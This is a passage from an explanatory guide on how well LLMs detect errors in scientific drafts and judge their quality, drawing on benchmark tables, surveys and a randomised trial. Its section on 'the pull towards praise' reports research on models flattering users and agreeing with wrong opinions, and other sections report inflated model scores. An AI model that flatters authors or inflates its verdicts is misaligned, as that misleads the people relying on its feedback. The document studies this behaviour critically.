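The team gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro two requests for a referee report, one a single sentence and the other nearly 6,000 words of instructions on what to check. Claude Opus 4.7 also received both requests inside Claude Code, where it could run programs and download papers. The ninth of the twelve systems was Skepthical, which the team built. It combines models from three companies with programs that check equations and arithmetic, and it downloads cited papers to compare them with the claims.

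The remaining three were review tools that already existed.

The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each system found.

| System | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |
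| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |
| Skepthical (own instructions) | | 70.6 | | 76.7 |

The choice of model had the largest effect on how many errors were found. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Long instructions helped the weaker models most, which narrowed the gap. The margins of error on these totals are roughly 5 to 9 points, so small differences between systems could be due to chance.

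The existing tools did worse. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the first 15 pages, found 40.7% of the errors in astrophysics. Two small open models trained for reviewing found under 3% in both fields, although one was trained on about 79,000 reviews of machine learning papers.

An author doesn't need 6,000 words of instructions to find most of these errors. The team also tried a 471-word request that named the four types of error and gave a short example of each. With it, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, results statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's. However, the short request produced many more false positives in astrophysics.

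### Tools that run code or fetch papers

The totals don't show the large differences between types of error. The next table gives the percentage of each type found with the long instructions, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2 / 57.8 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9 / 57.8 | 79.1 / 84.4 | 55.0 / 77.8 | 58.1 / 68.9 |
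| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 / 26.7 | 57.8 / 57.8 | 45.2 / 62.2 | 35.6 / 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 26.7 / 60.0 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 71.4 / 71.1 | 55.6 / 75.6 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 / 53.3 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 82.2 / 84.4 |

Running code helped Claude Opus 4.7 find errors in astrophysics papers. In Claude Code, where it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers, it found 12 percentage points more of the errors in numbers and 16 points more of the errors in mathematics than it did without tools. With the one-sentence request, it had the same tools but wrote no scripts, and it found fewer errors than it did without tools. In machine learning papers, which had fewer equations, the tools made no significant difference.

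In astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest type to find. A model can detect that 14 galaxies in one part of a draft have become 140 in another, but it can't determine from the draft whether a cited paper reported 14.3% or 16.5%. It has to read the cited paper unless it can recall the result. Claude Code could download papers but never did. Skepthical always did, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors. No other system found more than 26.7% with either the one-sentence request or the long instructions.

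This advantage disappeared in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude sort the citation errors and found that familiarity with the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45 in machine learning, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to know the machine learning literature better overall. Authors in less-documented fields can therefore expect results closer to those for astrophysics.

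Even Skepthical, which checks at most 13 statements per paper, missed more than half of the astrophysics citation errors, mostly because it never selected the affected sentence. For the most important citations, an author can do better by giving a model both the sentence and the cited paper and asking which passage supports the claim.

The systems generally found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, but still missed many of them. Across the ten systems that found a reasonable number of errors, the average detection rate for citation errors in astrophysics was 8.7% for subtle errors and 24.3% for blatant ones. For general errors, the systems found 53.5% of the subtle ones, which were mostly typos and slips in notation, but only 41.0% of the clear ones, such as a method that didn't match the results. A long list of corrected typos is therefore weak evidence that the model has checked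 the argument.

### False positives

For most systems, fewer than 10% of comments on clean copies were clearly false. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and 2.8% were false. For GPT-5.5 in astrophysics, the rate was 3.4% with the long instructions and 17.1% with the short ones.

Comments on mathematics were much less reliable than comments on general issues. The checks rejected 30% of mathematical comments in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general comments. These rates exclude ambiguous comments. They are less certain than the detection rates, because the LLM judges often disagreed about general comments and nobody compared their verdicts with a human's.

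The wording of a request can produce far more false alarms. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a test in which three openly available models looked for "clear errors" in published articles from eight journals. All three reported such errors in most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B did so in almost all. In a manual check of some of these reports, some were wrong, some were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point, and some were plausible. If a model reports clear errors in nearly every paper, its verdict doesn't help separate flawed papers from sound ones, and only the specific errors it names are worth checking.

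### Why other tests give different rates

Published detection rates range from almost zero to over 80%. The tests used different models, errors, prompts and rules for counting a detection.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether broken logic in a paper changes its automatic review. They used an LLM to trace how each paper's results supported its conclusions and findings, and then to break one of these links, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. They made other copies with harmless changes, such as British spelling. A system that detects broken logic should review the first set more critically and give it lower scores. None of the systems reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless changes. The method could detect a significant difference, since a simulated reviewer that always mentioned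 the error and lowered its score did show one.

The models in that test, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, date from 2024 and early 2025. The test also measured the overall tone and emphasis of reviews, which one correct comment among many might barely change. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 papers from the same collection and counted an error as found if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. Its system, a small model trained to keep a log of claims and open questions as it reads, found 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best competing system. Some of the errors missing from its reviews were in its log, which suggests that an author should ask for a complete list of problems rather than a referee report.

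*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is difficult by design. The team had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant errors that undermined a paper's main claims. Each model then searched for its own errors, and the team discarded the ones it found. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors survived this filtering. The final set contained 713 altered machine learning papers. Five models could each quote up to ten passages from a paper, with the most serious error first. The table shows how often the first few passages included the right one.

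| Model | First passage | First three | First six | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 therefore found 39.1% of errors that one search had already missed, and it would probably find a larger share of an ordinary mix of errors. Part of the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in the table comes from the length of their lists, since GPT-5 typically quoted nine passages and Gemini only four. An author who read only GPT-5's top three comments would miss about half of the errors it found.

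*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the planted errors when given a single request, and 71.6% when run inside OpenAIReview, a free tool that goes through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. The improvement was mainly in finding errors in prose. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85.2% of errors in experiments and 83.3% of false claims, but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas and numbers. The commercial tool Reviewer3, which reports only a few high-priority problems, found 26.5% of the planted errors.

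In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and Reviewer3 found 30.

| Test | Strongest models | When an error counts as found | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dycke and Gurevych | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 | The review becomes more critical | No significant change |
| Fang and colleagues | A trained 8B model; Qwen3.5-397B | The review lists it as a weakness | 27% |
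| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One of up to ten quoted passages contains it | 39.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | A comment quotes the passage and explains the error | 71.6% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | A comment matches it | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | LLM judges recognise it in the review | 70.6% in astrophysics, 81.1% in machine learning |

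The newer models found a higher share of the errors, but the tests with older or smaller models also used harder errors or stricter counting, so we can't tell from the table how much of the rise comes from better models. In Litvak's test, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found fewer errors than Opus 4.6 (52 versus 59), although that gap may be due to chance. The last three tests are more informative because their results agree. GPT-5.5 found roughly 60% to 80% of the errors in them, despite differences in field, error type and request. None of the tests includes the leading models of late 2026, which may find more.

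### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. When someone changes 14 galaxies to 140 in the abstract, the rest of the paper still has 14. If the authors miscounted, the wrong number would probably appear throughout the paper, and nothing would contradict it. Planted text can also read oddly. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 50 planted contradictions, and 34% did not flow well from the surrounding sentences.

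Nguyen and colleagues also warn that LLMs may plant the kinds of errors that LLMs detect. The mix of errors is artificial too, because Litvak spread them evenly over many categories. Nobody knows how common each category is in real papers, and the errors that models miss might be the most common ones.

Teo and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running one system, built on Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, on both planted and natural errors. Counting an error as found if any of four reviews mentioned it, they report that the system found over 70% of planted contradictions of a paper's main claims. In papers withdrawn from arXiv by their authors because of an error, it found 16% of the errors, or 26% if a similar complaint also counted. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, where the system may be weaker, and some withdrawal notices were so vague that a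 correct comment might not match them. These differences probably explain some of the drop, but it is too large to disregard.

Natural errors are sometimes easier to find. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of the known equation and proof errors in a set of mathematics and computer science papers. The test included only clearly verifiable errors, which favours the model. Together, the two results suggest that detection rates for planted errors are closer to an upper estimate than a typical rate for an author's own mistakes.

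Language models are particularly weak at noticing missing material. In Litvak's test, every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement about which measures and exclusions the authors had reported. The researcher with the hand-washing study could easily forget to mention that the dispensers on one ward broke in week four. Nothing in her draft would reveal the omission, so comparing the draft with her notes and a reporting checklist for her field would work better than asking a model.

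### What a clean report means

Suppose a draft contains five errors and a model finds each with a probability of 60%. If the detections are independent, the chance that it finds all five is

0.6^5 = 0.078, or about 8%

| Errors found out of five | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 8% |

An author who corrects everything the model found would still have at least one of the five errors left 92% of the time, and two on average. These figures assume that the model detects each error independently, which is reasonable because Zubeldia and colleagues found that the number of errors detected varied from paper to paper about as much as independent chances would predict. But the chance of detection depends heavily on the type of error. If two of the five were citation errors with an 18% detection rate, and the other three had a 75% rate, the model would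 find all five only about 1% of the time (0.18² × 0.75³ = 0.014).

When a model finds no errors in a draft, that is weak evidence that the draft is sound. Suppose that 50 of 100 drafts contain one error each, and that the model misses the error in 20 of them and raises no false alarms. It then reports no errors in 70 drafts, of which 20 (29%) contain one. In this example, a report of no errors lowers the chance of an error from 50% to 29%.

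Asking the same model to check a draft again may add little. Litvak ran the general models three times on the same papers, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. A second clean report from the same model may therefore give little further assurance that the draft is free of errors.

Adding a different model helps more. In Litvak's test, the general models together found 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised this to 93. Nguyen and colleagues combined six models in OpenAIReview, which raised the share of errors found from 71.6% to 83.3%. If the six models had missed errors independently, they would together have found over 99%, so an error that one model misses is often hard for the others too. Using several models also means checking several lists of comments.

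### Why this task is safer than most

When a model drafts or polishes text, its errors go into the paper unless the author catches them. If the model only comments on a draft, missing an error leaves the draft no worse, and a false positive does no harm if the author checks it before changing anything. The author also knows what to check, because each comment points to a possible problem.

The main drawback is the time it takes to check the comments. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and made about 23 comments per paper. Some of the other comments may have identified real mistakes in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them. Of the 283 comments that users voted down on OpenAIReview's public website, Nguyen and colleagues classed 38.5% as false positives, 17.3% as trivial and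 15.2% as unreasonable requests for more detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, so these figures do not show how often comments are bad.

A researcher who accepts a false positive without checking it can add an error to the draft, for example by changing a correct equation because a model objected to it. Since many of the comments on mathematics were false, she should work through the calculation herself or ask the model for a short program that tests it. She should also have the model find errors without fixing them, so that it does not rewrite passages she has not yet judged.

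The other danger is false confidence, which Zubeldia and colleagues list among the risks of such tools because detection is so uneven. In an invented example, an author who rereads her draft carefully finds half of the errors of each type, while a model finds 80% of the number errors but only 20% of the citation errors. If she and the model miss errors independently, 10% of the number errors and 40% of the citation errors remain after both checks.

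| What she does | Number errors left | Citation errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads, without a model | 50% | 50% |
| Uses the model and rereads | 10% | 40% |
| Uses the model and doesn't reread | 20% | 80% |

Using the model and also rereading the draft works best for both number errors and citation errors. An author who skips rereading because of the model's report will have fewer number errors than if she had reread without a model, but many more citation errors. None of these studies measured how often authors reread less after an AI check. An author who is short of time could use the model to check the arithmetic and reread the citations herself.

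## Judging a draft's quality and advising its author

An author can check an error that a model reports, but she can't check a verdict that her paper is good, new or important in the same way. Suppose the researcher with the hand-washing study asks a chat model whether her draft is ready for a leading journal, and it answers that the study is sound but adds little to earlier work on reminders. She can look up the earlier work, but how much her study adds is a matter of opinion, and the journal's reviewers may disagree about it. Tests with planted errors don't measure this kind of judgement, so a model that finds most of the mistakes in a draft may still judge its worth poorly.

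### Experts as the yardstick

Researchers usually test a model's verdicts against experts' verdicts, which are themselves unreliable. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scores from the best setup, which used Google's Gemma 3 27B, correlated at 0.263 with the expert reviewers' average score. Individual reviewers' scores correlated with one another at only 0.186 on average.

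The model seems to beat the experts, but it had an easier target. Averaging several reviewers cancels out some of their individual quirks, so anyone's scores will match the average better than they match one person's. If reviewers' scores have a correlation of r with one another, the expected correlation between a new reviewer and the average of k others is

r × √k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

If two reviewers' scores correlate at r = 0.186, an extra human reviewer's scores would correlate at about 0.28 with the average of three reviewers. That reviewer would therefore have done about as well as the model, or slightly better. When the study compared the model with individual reviewers, the reviewers agreed with one another more than the model agreed with them.

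### Where the research started

Much of the later work builds on *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 write a review outline for each of 3,096 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and 1,709 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. A program then listed the separate points in the GPT-4 and human reviews and matched those with the same meaning.

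overlap = GPT-4's points that a reviewer also made ÷ all of GPT-4's points

For the *Nature* journals, the overlap between GPT-4's comments and a single human reviewer's was 30.85%, compared with 28.58% between two human reviewers. For ICLR, the figures were 39.23% and 35.25%. The overlap for the *Nature* journals fell to 0.43% when the researchers compared GPT-4's comments on one paper with human comments on another, so GPT-4 was not just giving generic advice.

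Overlap measures whether two reviewers raised the same point, so it doesn't establish that the point was correct or important. GPT-4 made 31.67% of the points that three or more reviewers had raised about a *Nature*-family paper, but only 11.39% of those that a single reviewer had raised. At ICLR, its overlap with human reviewers was 47.09% for rejected papers and 30.63% for papers chosen for a talk. The overlap between two human reviewers was also higher for rejected papers. An author can therefore expect such feedback to help more with a draft that has obvious weaknesses than with a strong one.

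The team also surveyed 308 researchers who had volunteered to receive GPT-4's comments on their own papers. Of these, 57.4% found the comments helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. Since then, researchers have asked newer models for scores as well as comments, conferences have tried out AI reviews, and a randomised trial has tested whether authors act on the advice.

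### How well scores track quality

Models from 2024 gave high scores to almost every paper. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had five models review 1,683 conference papers that human reviewers had broadly agreed were good, borderline or weak. The models overrated the borderline and weak papers in particular.

GPT-4o's written comments also differed little between good and weak papers. Li and colleagues counted the scientific terms in each review, such as the names of methods and tasks. In the section on weaknesses, human reviewers used an average of 9.1 terms for good papers and 13.7 for weak ones, while GPT-4o used 3.7 and 3.9. Term counts are a crude measure of depth, since one short objection can justify rejecting a paper, but a reviewer who can tell good papers from weak ones should have more to criticise in the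 weak ones.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. When the models saw only the text, both gave every group an average score between 7.0 and 7.2. When they also saw the figures, they gave higher scores and found fewer of the planted errors. Half of the reviews written without figures described figures anyway.

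Alharbi also tested for favouritism by attributing the same papers to highly ranked universities or to invented ones with modest names. The scores hardly changed (7.44 and 7.38 for Qwen, compared with 7.43 without names). Earlier studies of LLM reviewers had found a bias towards prestigious institutions, so this is encouraging. But it is weak evidence of fairness, because these models' scores hardly responded to the quality of the papers either.

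Some but not all newer models do better. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), people gave ICLR 2026 papers an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave them 6.8 and versions of Llama and Qwen gave them 7.9. People scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones, GPT-5 scored them 0.87 points higher, and the other two models gave both groups nearly the same scores.

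Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared three leading models from early 2026 on 300 papers from the same conference. Of these, 100 had been rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted for talks, a greater honour. The table shows the median score for each group on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
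|---|---|---|---|
| People (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished talks from posters. Gemini was lenient throughout. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored rejected papers and posters about as people did, but scored talks lower than people did.

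The comparison favours the human reviewers because the conference used their ratings to decide which papers to accept. But the models may also have an advantage. Alharbi points out that the public copy of an accepted ICLR paper is normally the final version, revised after review, while the public copy of a rejected paper is the one the reviewers saw. Part of what the models detected may therefore be improvements made after acceptance.

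Closeness to human scores can also be misleading, because a reviewer can be close without distinguishing better papers from worse ones. *Style over Substance?* put reviewers' scores for 504 ICLR papers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the closeness of two scores as 1 minus the difference between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was closer to the average human score (0.882) than another human reviewer was (0.835), while GPT-5.5 scored 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791. But if three papers have human averages of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a reviewer who gives all three 0.5 would get closeness scores of 0.8, 1 and 0.8, an average of 0.87.

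The study's other measure avoids this problem. Sonnet 4.6 would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score therefore carries some information, but an author learns little from a model preferring her draft to a colleague's.

Nearly all these tests use machine learning conferences, which publish their reviews. There is less evidence from other fields. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) describes a study that compared ChatGPT's quality scores with citation counts in many disciplines and found that the match varied greatly by field. It also describes a test on the journal platform F1000Research, in which ChatGPT could not predict the reviewers' decisions from titles and abstracts alone.

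### Reviews that people submitted

Some reviewers already use LLMs to write their reviews, although ICLR forbids it. A detection program classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as LLM-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared LLM-generated and human reviews of about 9,000 papers that had one of each. The average score was 4.43 in the LLM-generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The study's abstract describes the gap as a full point, but these averages differ by 0.3.

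That is far smaller than the gaps of two points or more in some of the tests above. One likely reason is that reviewers who let a model write the text may still choose the score themselves. The detector can also make mistakes, which would shrink any measured difference.

A randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, fits this explanation. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the organisers assigned some reviewers to a permissive policy on LLM use and others to a conservative one. Among 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the permissive policy led to slightly longer reviews but had little effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or the quality of the reviews. Letting reviewers use a model appears to change much less than replacing them with one.

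### What models and people look for

Abdulhai and colleagues also had an LLM sort the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in each review. People and models emphasised different things, and the two other studies that examined this found the same.

| Study | Models raised more often | People raised more often |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, GPT-4 | Implications of the research (7.3 times as often); tests on more datasets (2.2 times) | Novelty (10.7 times); tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes (6.7 times) |
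| Abdulhai and colleagues, reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 | Reproducibility (2.4 times); whether a method works at larger scale (1.8 times) | Lack of clarity (1.6 times); relevance (1.3 times) |
| Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, three models from 2026 | Missing comparisons with standard methods | Computing cost |

The differences are not consistent across studies. GPT-4 wrote about a paper's implications far more often than people did, while the LLM-generated reviews of 2026 mentioned relevance less often. The studies used different categories, so the models may have changed less than the table suggests. In all three studies, though, the models often made requests that would suit almost any paper, such as another dataset or baseline. The researcher with the hand-washing study might get a sensible request for a second hospital but no comment on whether her explanation for the doctors'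 behaviour is convincing.

### Judging novelty

Novelty is the hardest of these judgements to delegate, because it depends on everything others have already published. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a deliberately easy version of the task. The researchers searched the ICLR 2026 reviews for remarks about originality and formed two groups of papers. The novel group contained highly rated accepted papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The other group contained poorly rated rejected papers whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised. The models saw only the abstracts, with the results removed.

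When a model judged one abstract at a time, its average F1 for the two labels ranged from 60.7 to 80.5 out of 100. An ordinary draft falls between the extremes those labels describe, so it should be harder to judge.

The wording of the request mattered as much as the choice of model. Removing a warning not to credit trivial contributions raised GPT-5.4's score by 10 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Wording had a larger effect when the models compared two ideas, one from a novel human abstract and one made up by an LLM. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 points lower when the researchers simply asked which idea was novel than when they told it that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not.

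The verdicts are unstable even if some of the researchers' labels are wrong. Accuracy on the same pairs differed by 52.6 points, so the model must have changed its answer on at least 52.6% of them. The observed figure was 55.8%, and at most one of two different answers to the same pair can be right.

Access to related literature did not reliably improve the models' judgments. Giving them five related abstracts raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. In one case it led to a mistake: a model had correctly called an idea novel because it joined two concepts, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ones. An agent built on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web search, scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts and cost ten times as much.

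Models may judge a full draft better than an abstract because it contains more information. Still, a general chat model's opinion of a draft's novelty is no safer than its opinion of a hypothesis, and LLM judges were also poor at rating hypotheses. "Is this new?" is therefore a poor question to ask. The author can instead ask which earlier studies come closest and how each one differs from hers, then read them. The model may miss a study, but she can check every one it names.

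### The pull towards praise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Preference training probably encourages it, since people tend to prefer agreeable answers. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training for human approval may also explain why models' edits made essays more emotional and more positive in tone, but they did not test this.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with a wrong opinion much more often when the prompt began "I believe" than when it began "They believe". Claiming to be an expert made no real difference. The experiment used statements of opinion, not drafts, but it suggests that a model may comment more frankly on a draft introduced with "Here is a paper I am reviewing" than with "Here is my paper".

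Asking a model to be harsh can also make its reviews too negative. Leblanc and Picek (2026), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews at two computer science events. In early tests for the first event, GPT-4o's reviews were too positive to be useful, so the organisers added the instruction "Act more like a Reviewer 2", using the nickname for a hostile referee. Several authors then found the AI reviewer too strict. For the second event, a regional workshop, the organisers used GPT-5.2 and asked it to apply the standards of a top conference. One author reported that human reviewers gave their paper two accepts and a weak accept, while the model's scores averaged a weak reject and its review magnified limitations that the paper stated openly.

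A model's overall verdict on a draft depends heavily on the request. An author who wants criticism can name the target journal and ask for the three most likely reasons for rejection, with the passage behind each one. The model will produce three reasons even if the paper is excellent, so getting them does not in itself mean the paper is weak.

Flattery may harm a text less than expected. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised short pieces of writing after feedback from an AI with one of four personas, from objective to extremely flattering. Quality rose by an average of 0.337 points on a five-point scale with the objective persona and 0.239 with the most flattering one, but the differences between personas were not statistically significant after accounting for the quality of the first drafts. These were everyday writing tasks, where encouragement may be enough to prompt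 useful revision. In a scientific paper, the greater danger of praise is that the author submits too early.

### What authors and editors think of the advice

Authors generally like AI feedback. At the two events that Leblanc and Picek studied, 83.9% of the 56 authors who answered the survey found the AI review useful, 80.4% said it raised issues that the human reviewers had missed, and 82.1% used at least some of it in their final version. Most trusted it less than the human reviews, and 16.1% reported comments that were clearly wrong, misleading or irrelevant. A common complaint was that the model applied the wrong standards. At one event, a competition whose participants write short notes on their systems, it criticised the notes for not being full research articles.

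Authors in larger trials were similarly enthusiastic. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) summarises pilots at ICML and STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, in which authors received comments from Google's Paper Assistant Tool before submitting. Of the participants, 92.1% found the comments helpful and 87.3% said they made the paper clearer. Among theory authors, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses after an AI review pilot at the AI conference AAAI-26. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than the conference's reviewers and chairs did.

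All these opinions come from people who chose to give them. Authors are also not neutral judges of comments on their own work, and may prefer comments that are easy to act on.

Editors are better placed to compare reviews, but the evidence from them is preliminary. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues plan to compare five LLMs with human reviewers on 200 submissions to four BMJ Group medical journals. The results so far cover 25 LLM reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions to *The BMJ*. An experienced editor rated each review on a five-point scale, using a standard questionnaire.

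| Quality of the review | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying strengths and weaknesses | 4.12 | 2.70 |
| Useful comments on writing, tables and figures | 3.72 | 1.80 |
| Constructiveness | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Five submissions are too few to generalise from, and a second editor has yet to rate the reviews. The questionnaire also measures how good a review is as advice, so a well-organised review can score highly without finding a paper's main flaw. Length may help the models too. LLM reviews are usually much longer than human ones, and an earlier experiment, described in the ICML study, found that evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding information.

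### Does the advice change papers?

The strongest evidence about how LLM feedback affects authors comes from a randomised trial in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned preprints posted on arXiv between January and June 2024 to receive feedback or not. In June or August 2024, authors in the feedback group received an email with a link to a private page containing an LLM's review of their paper, alternative titles and a grammar check. The team analysed 31,020 papers after excluding those whose authors had already posted a new version.

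Over the next month, authors posted an average of 0.044 revised versions per paper in the feedback group and 0.039 in the control group, a statistically significant relative increase of 12.55%. That is about five extra revisions for every 1,000 papers, or between 75 and 80 across the 15,542 papers in the feedback group. Many authors probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the feedback must be larger, but the trial can't show by how much.

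The increase was concentrated among authors who may have had less access to expert comments. Revisions rose by 19.9% for papers with no contacted author in a country where English is an official language, by 18.9% for early-career authors and by 20.2% for authors with less-cited work. The effect was not significant for the more advantaged groups. It was close to zero for authors in English-speaking countries. In the other two comparisons, a significant result for one group and a non-significant result for the other does not prove that the effect differed between them.

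The trial counted revisions and did not measure whether they made the papers better. A new version that corrects a flawed analysis counts the same as one that adds an unnecessary paragraph or changes a correct statement because the model objected to it. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers used a program to sort the edits. They found little difference in spelling and formatting changes and a tendency towards more changes of substance, for example in how authors discussed novelty or ethics. Changes of substance can also make a paper worse, and the trial did not follow the papers to publication or have experts compare the versions.

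The experiment also doesn't show that the content of the feedback caused the revisions. Any email about a paper might remind its author to upload a corrected version that was already waiting. Wang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback, but thought authors would treat it as spam. They argue that authors must have engaged with the comments, because the feedback group used LLMs slightly more in later papers (an estimated 15.0% of the text of their abstracts, compared with 14.2% in the control group). But an email advertising AI feedback might also draw authors' attention to AI tools, even if they ignored its advice.

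Scoring a revised draft with another model would not settle whether it has improved. On the publishing platform described in *AiraXiv* (2026), papers that authors resubmitted after AI feedback generally received higher AI scores than the first versions. *Review Arcade* (2026) connects such results to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A paper can score higher because it is better, or because it now includes the extra datasets and baseline comparisons often suggested in AI feedback. An author who revises until the score stops rising cannot tell which has happened. She can instead ask for comments without a score and decide whether she would have accepted each one from a colleague.

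## Risks that remain when the text is accurate

An author who has checked every reference and restored every qualification the model removed may end up with an accurate paper. She may still have broken her journal's rules by not disclosing that she used a model, or have given unpublished data to a company that stores it. Other harms affect her readers, and possibly her own ability to write.

### What journals allow

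Almost no highly ranked journal bans AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the policies of 5,114 such journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 allowed AI if authors declared it, 27 banned it, two allowed it without a declaration, and 1,529 had no policy. By October, nearly 800 more journals required a declaration. Of the journals requiring one, 96.8% permitted AI for writing and editing.

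Such policies often treat all writing help alike. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from STM, a trade association of academic publishers, separates nine uses so that publishers can set a rule for each. Correcting and refining the author's language is one class, translation is another, and suggesting references is a third. The drafting class includes requests that significantly expand or rewrite a text, so a heavy paraphrase is in the same class as a paragraph written from a prompt.

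Two of the largest publishers updated their AI rules in August 2026. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* sorts uses into green (permitted), amber (caution) and red (forbidden). Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* also distinguishes between tasks, but without colour categories.

| Task | Springer Nature | Elsevier |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Green for testing a research question; red for presenting a model's hypotheses as one's own | Permitted; declare |
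| Outlining | Green | Permitted; declare |
| Summarising literature | Amber | Permitted; declare |
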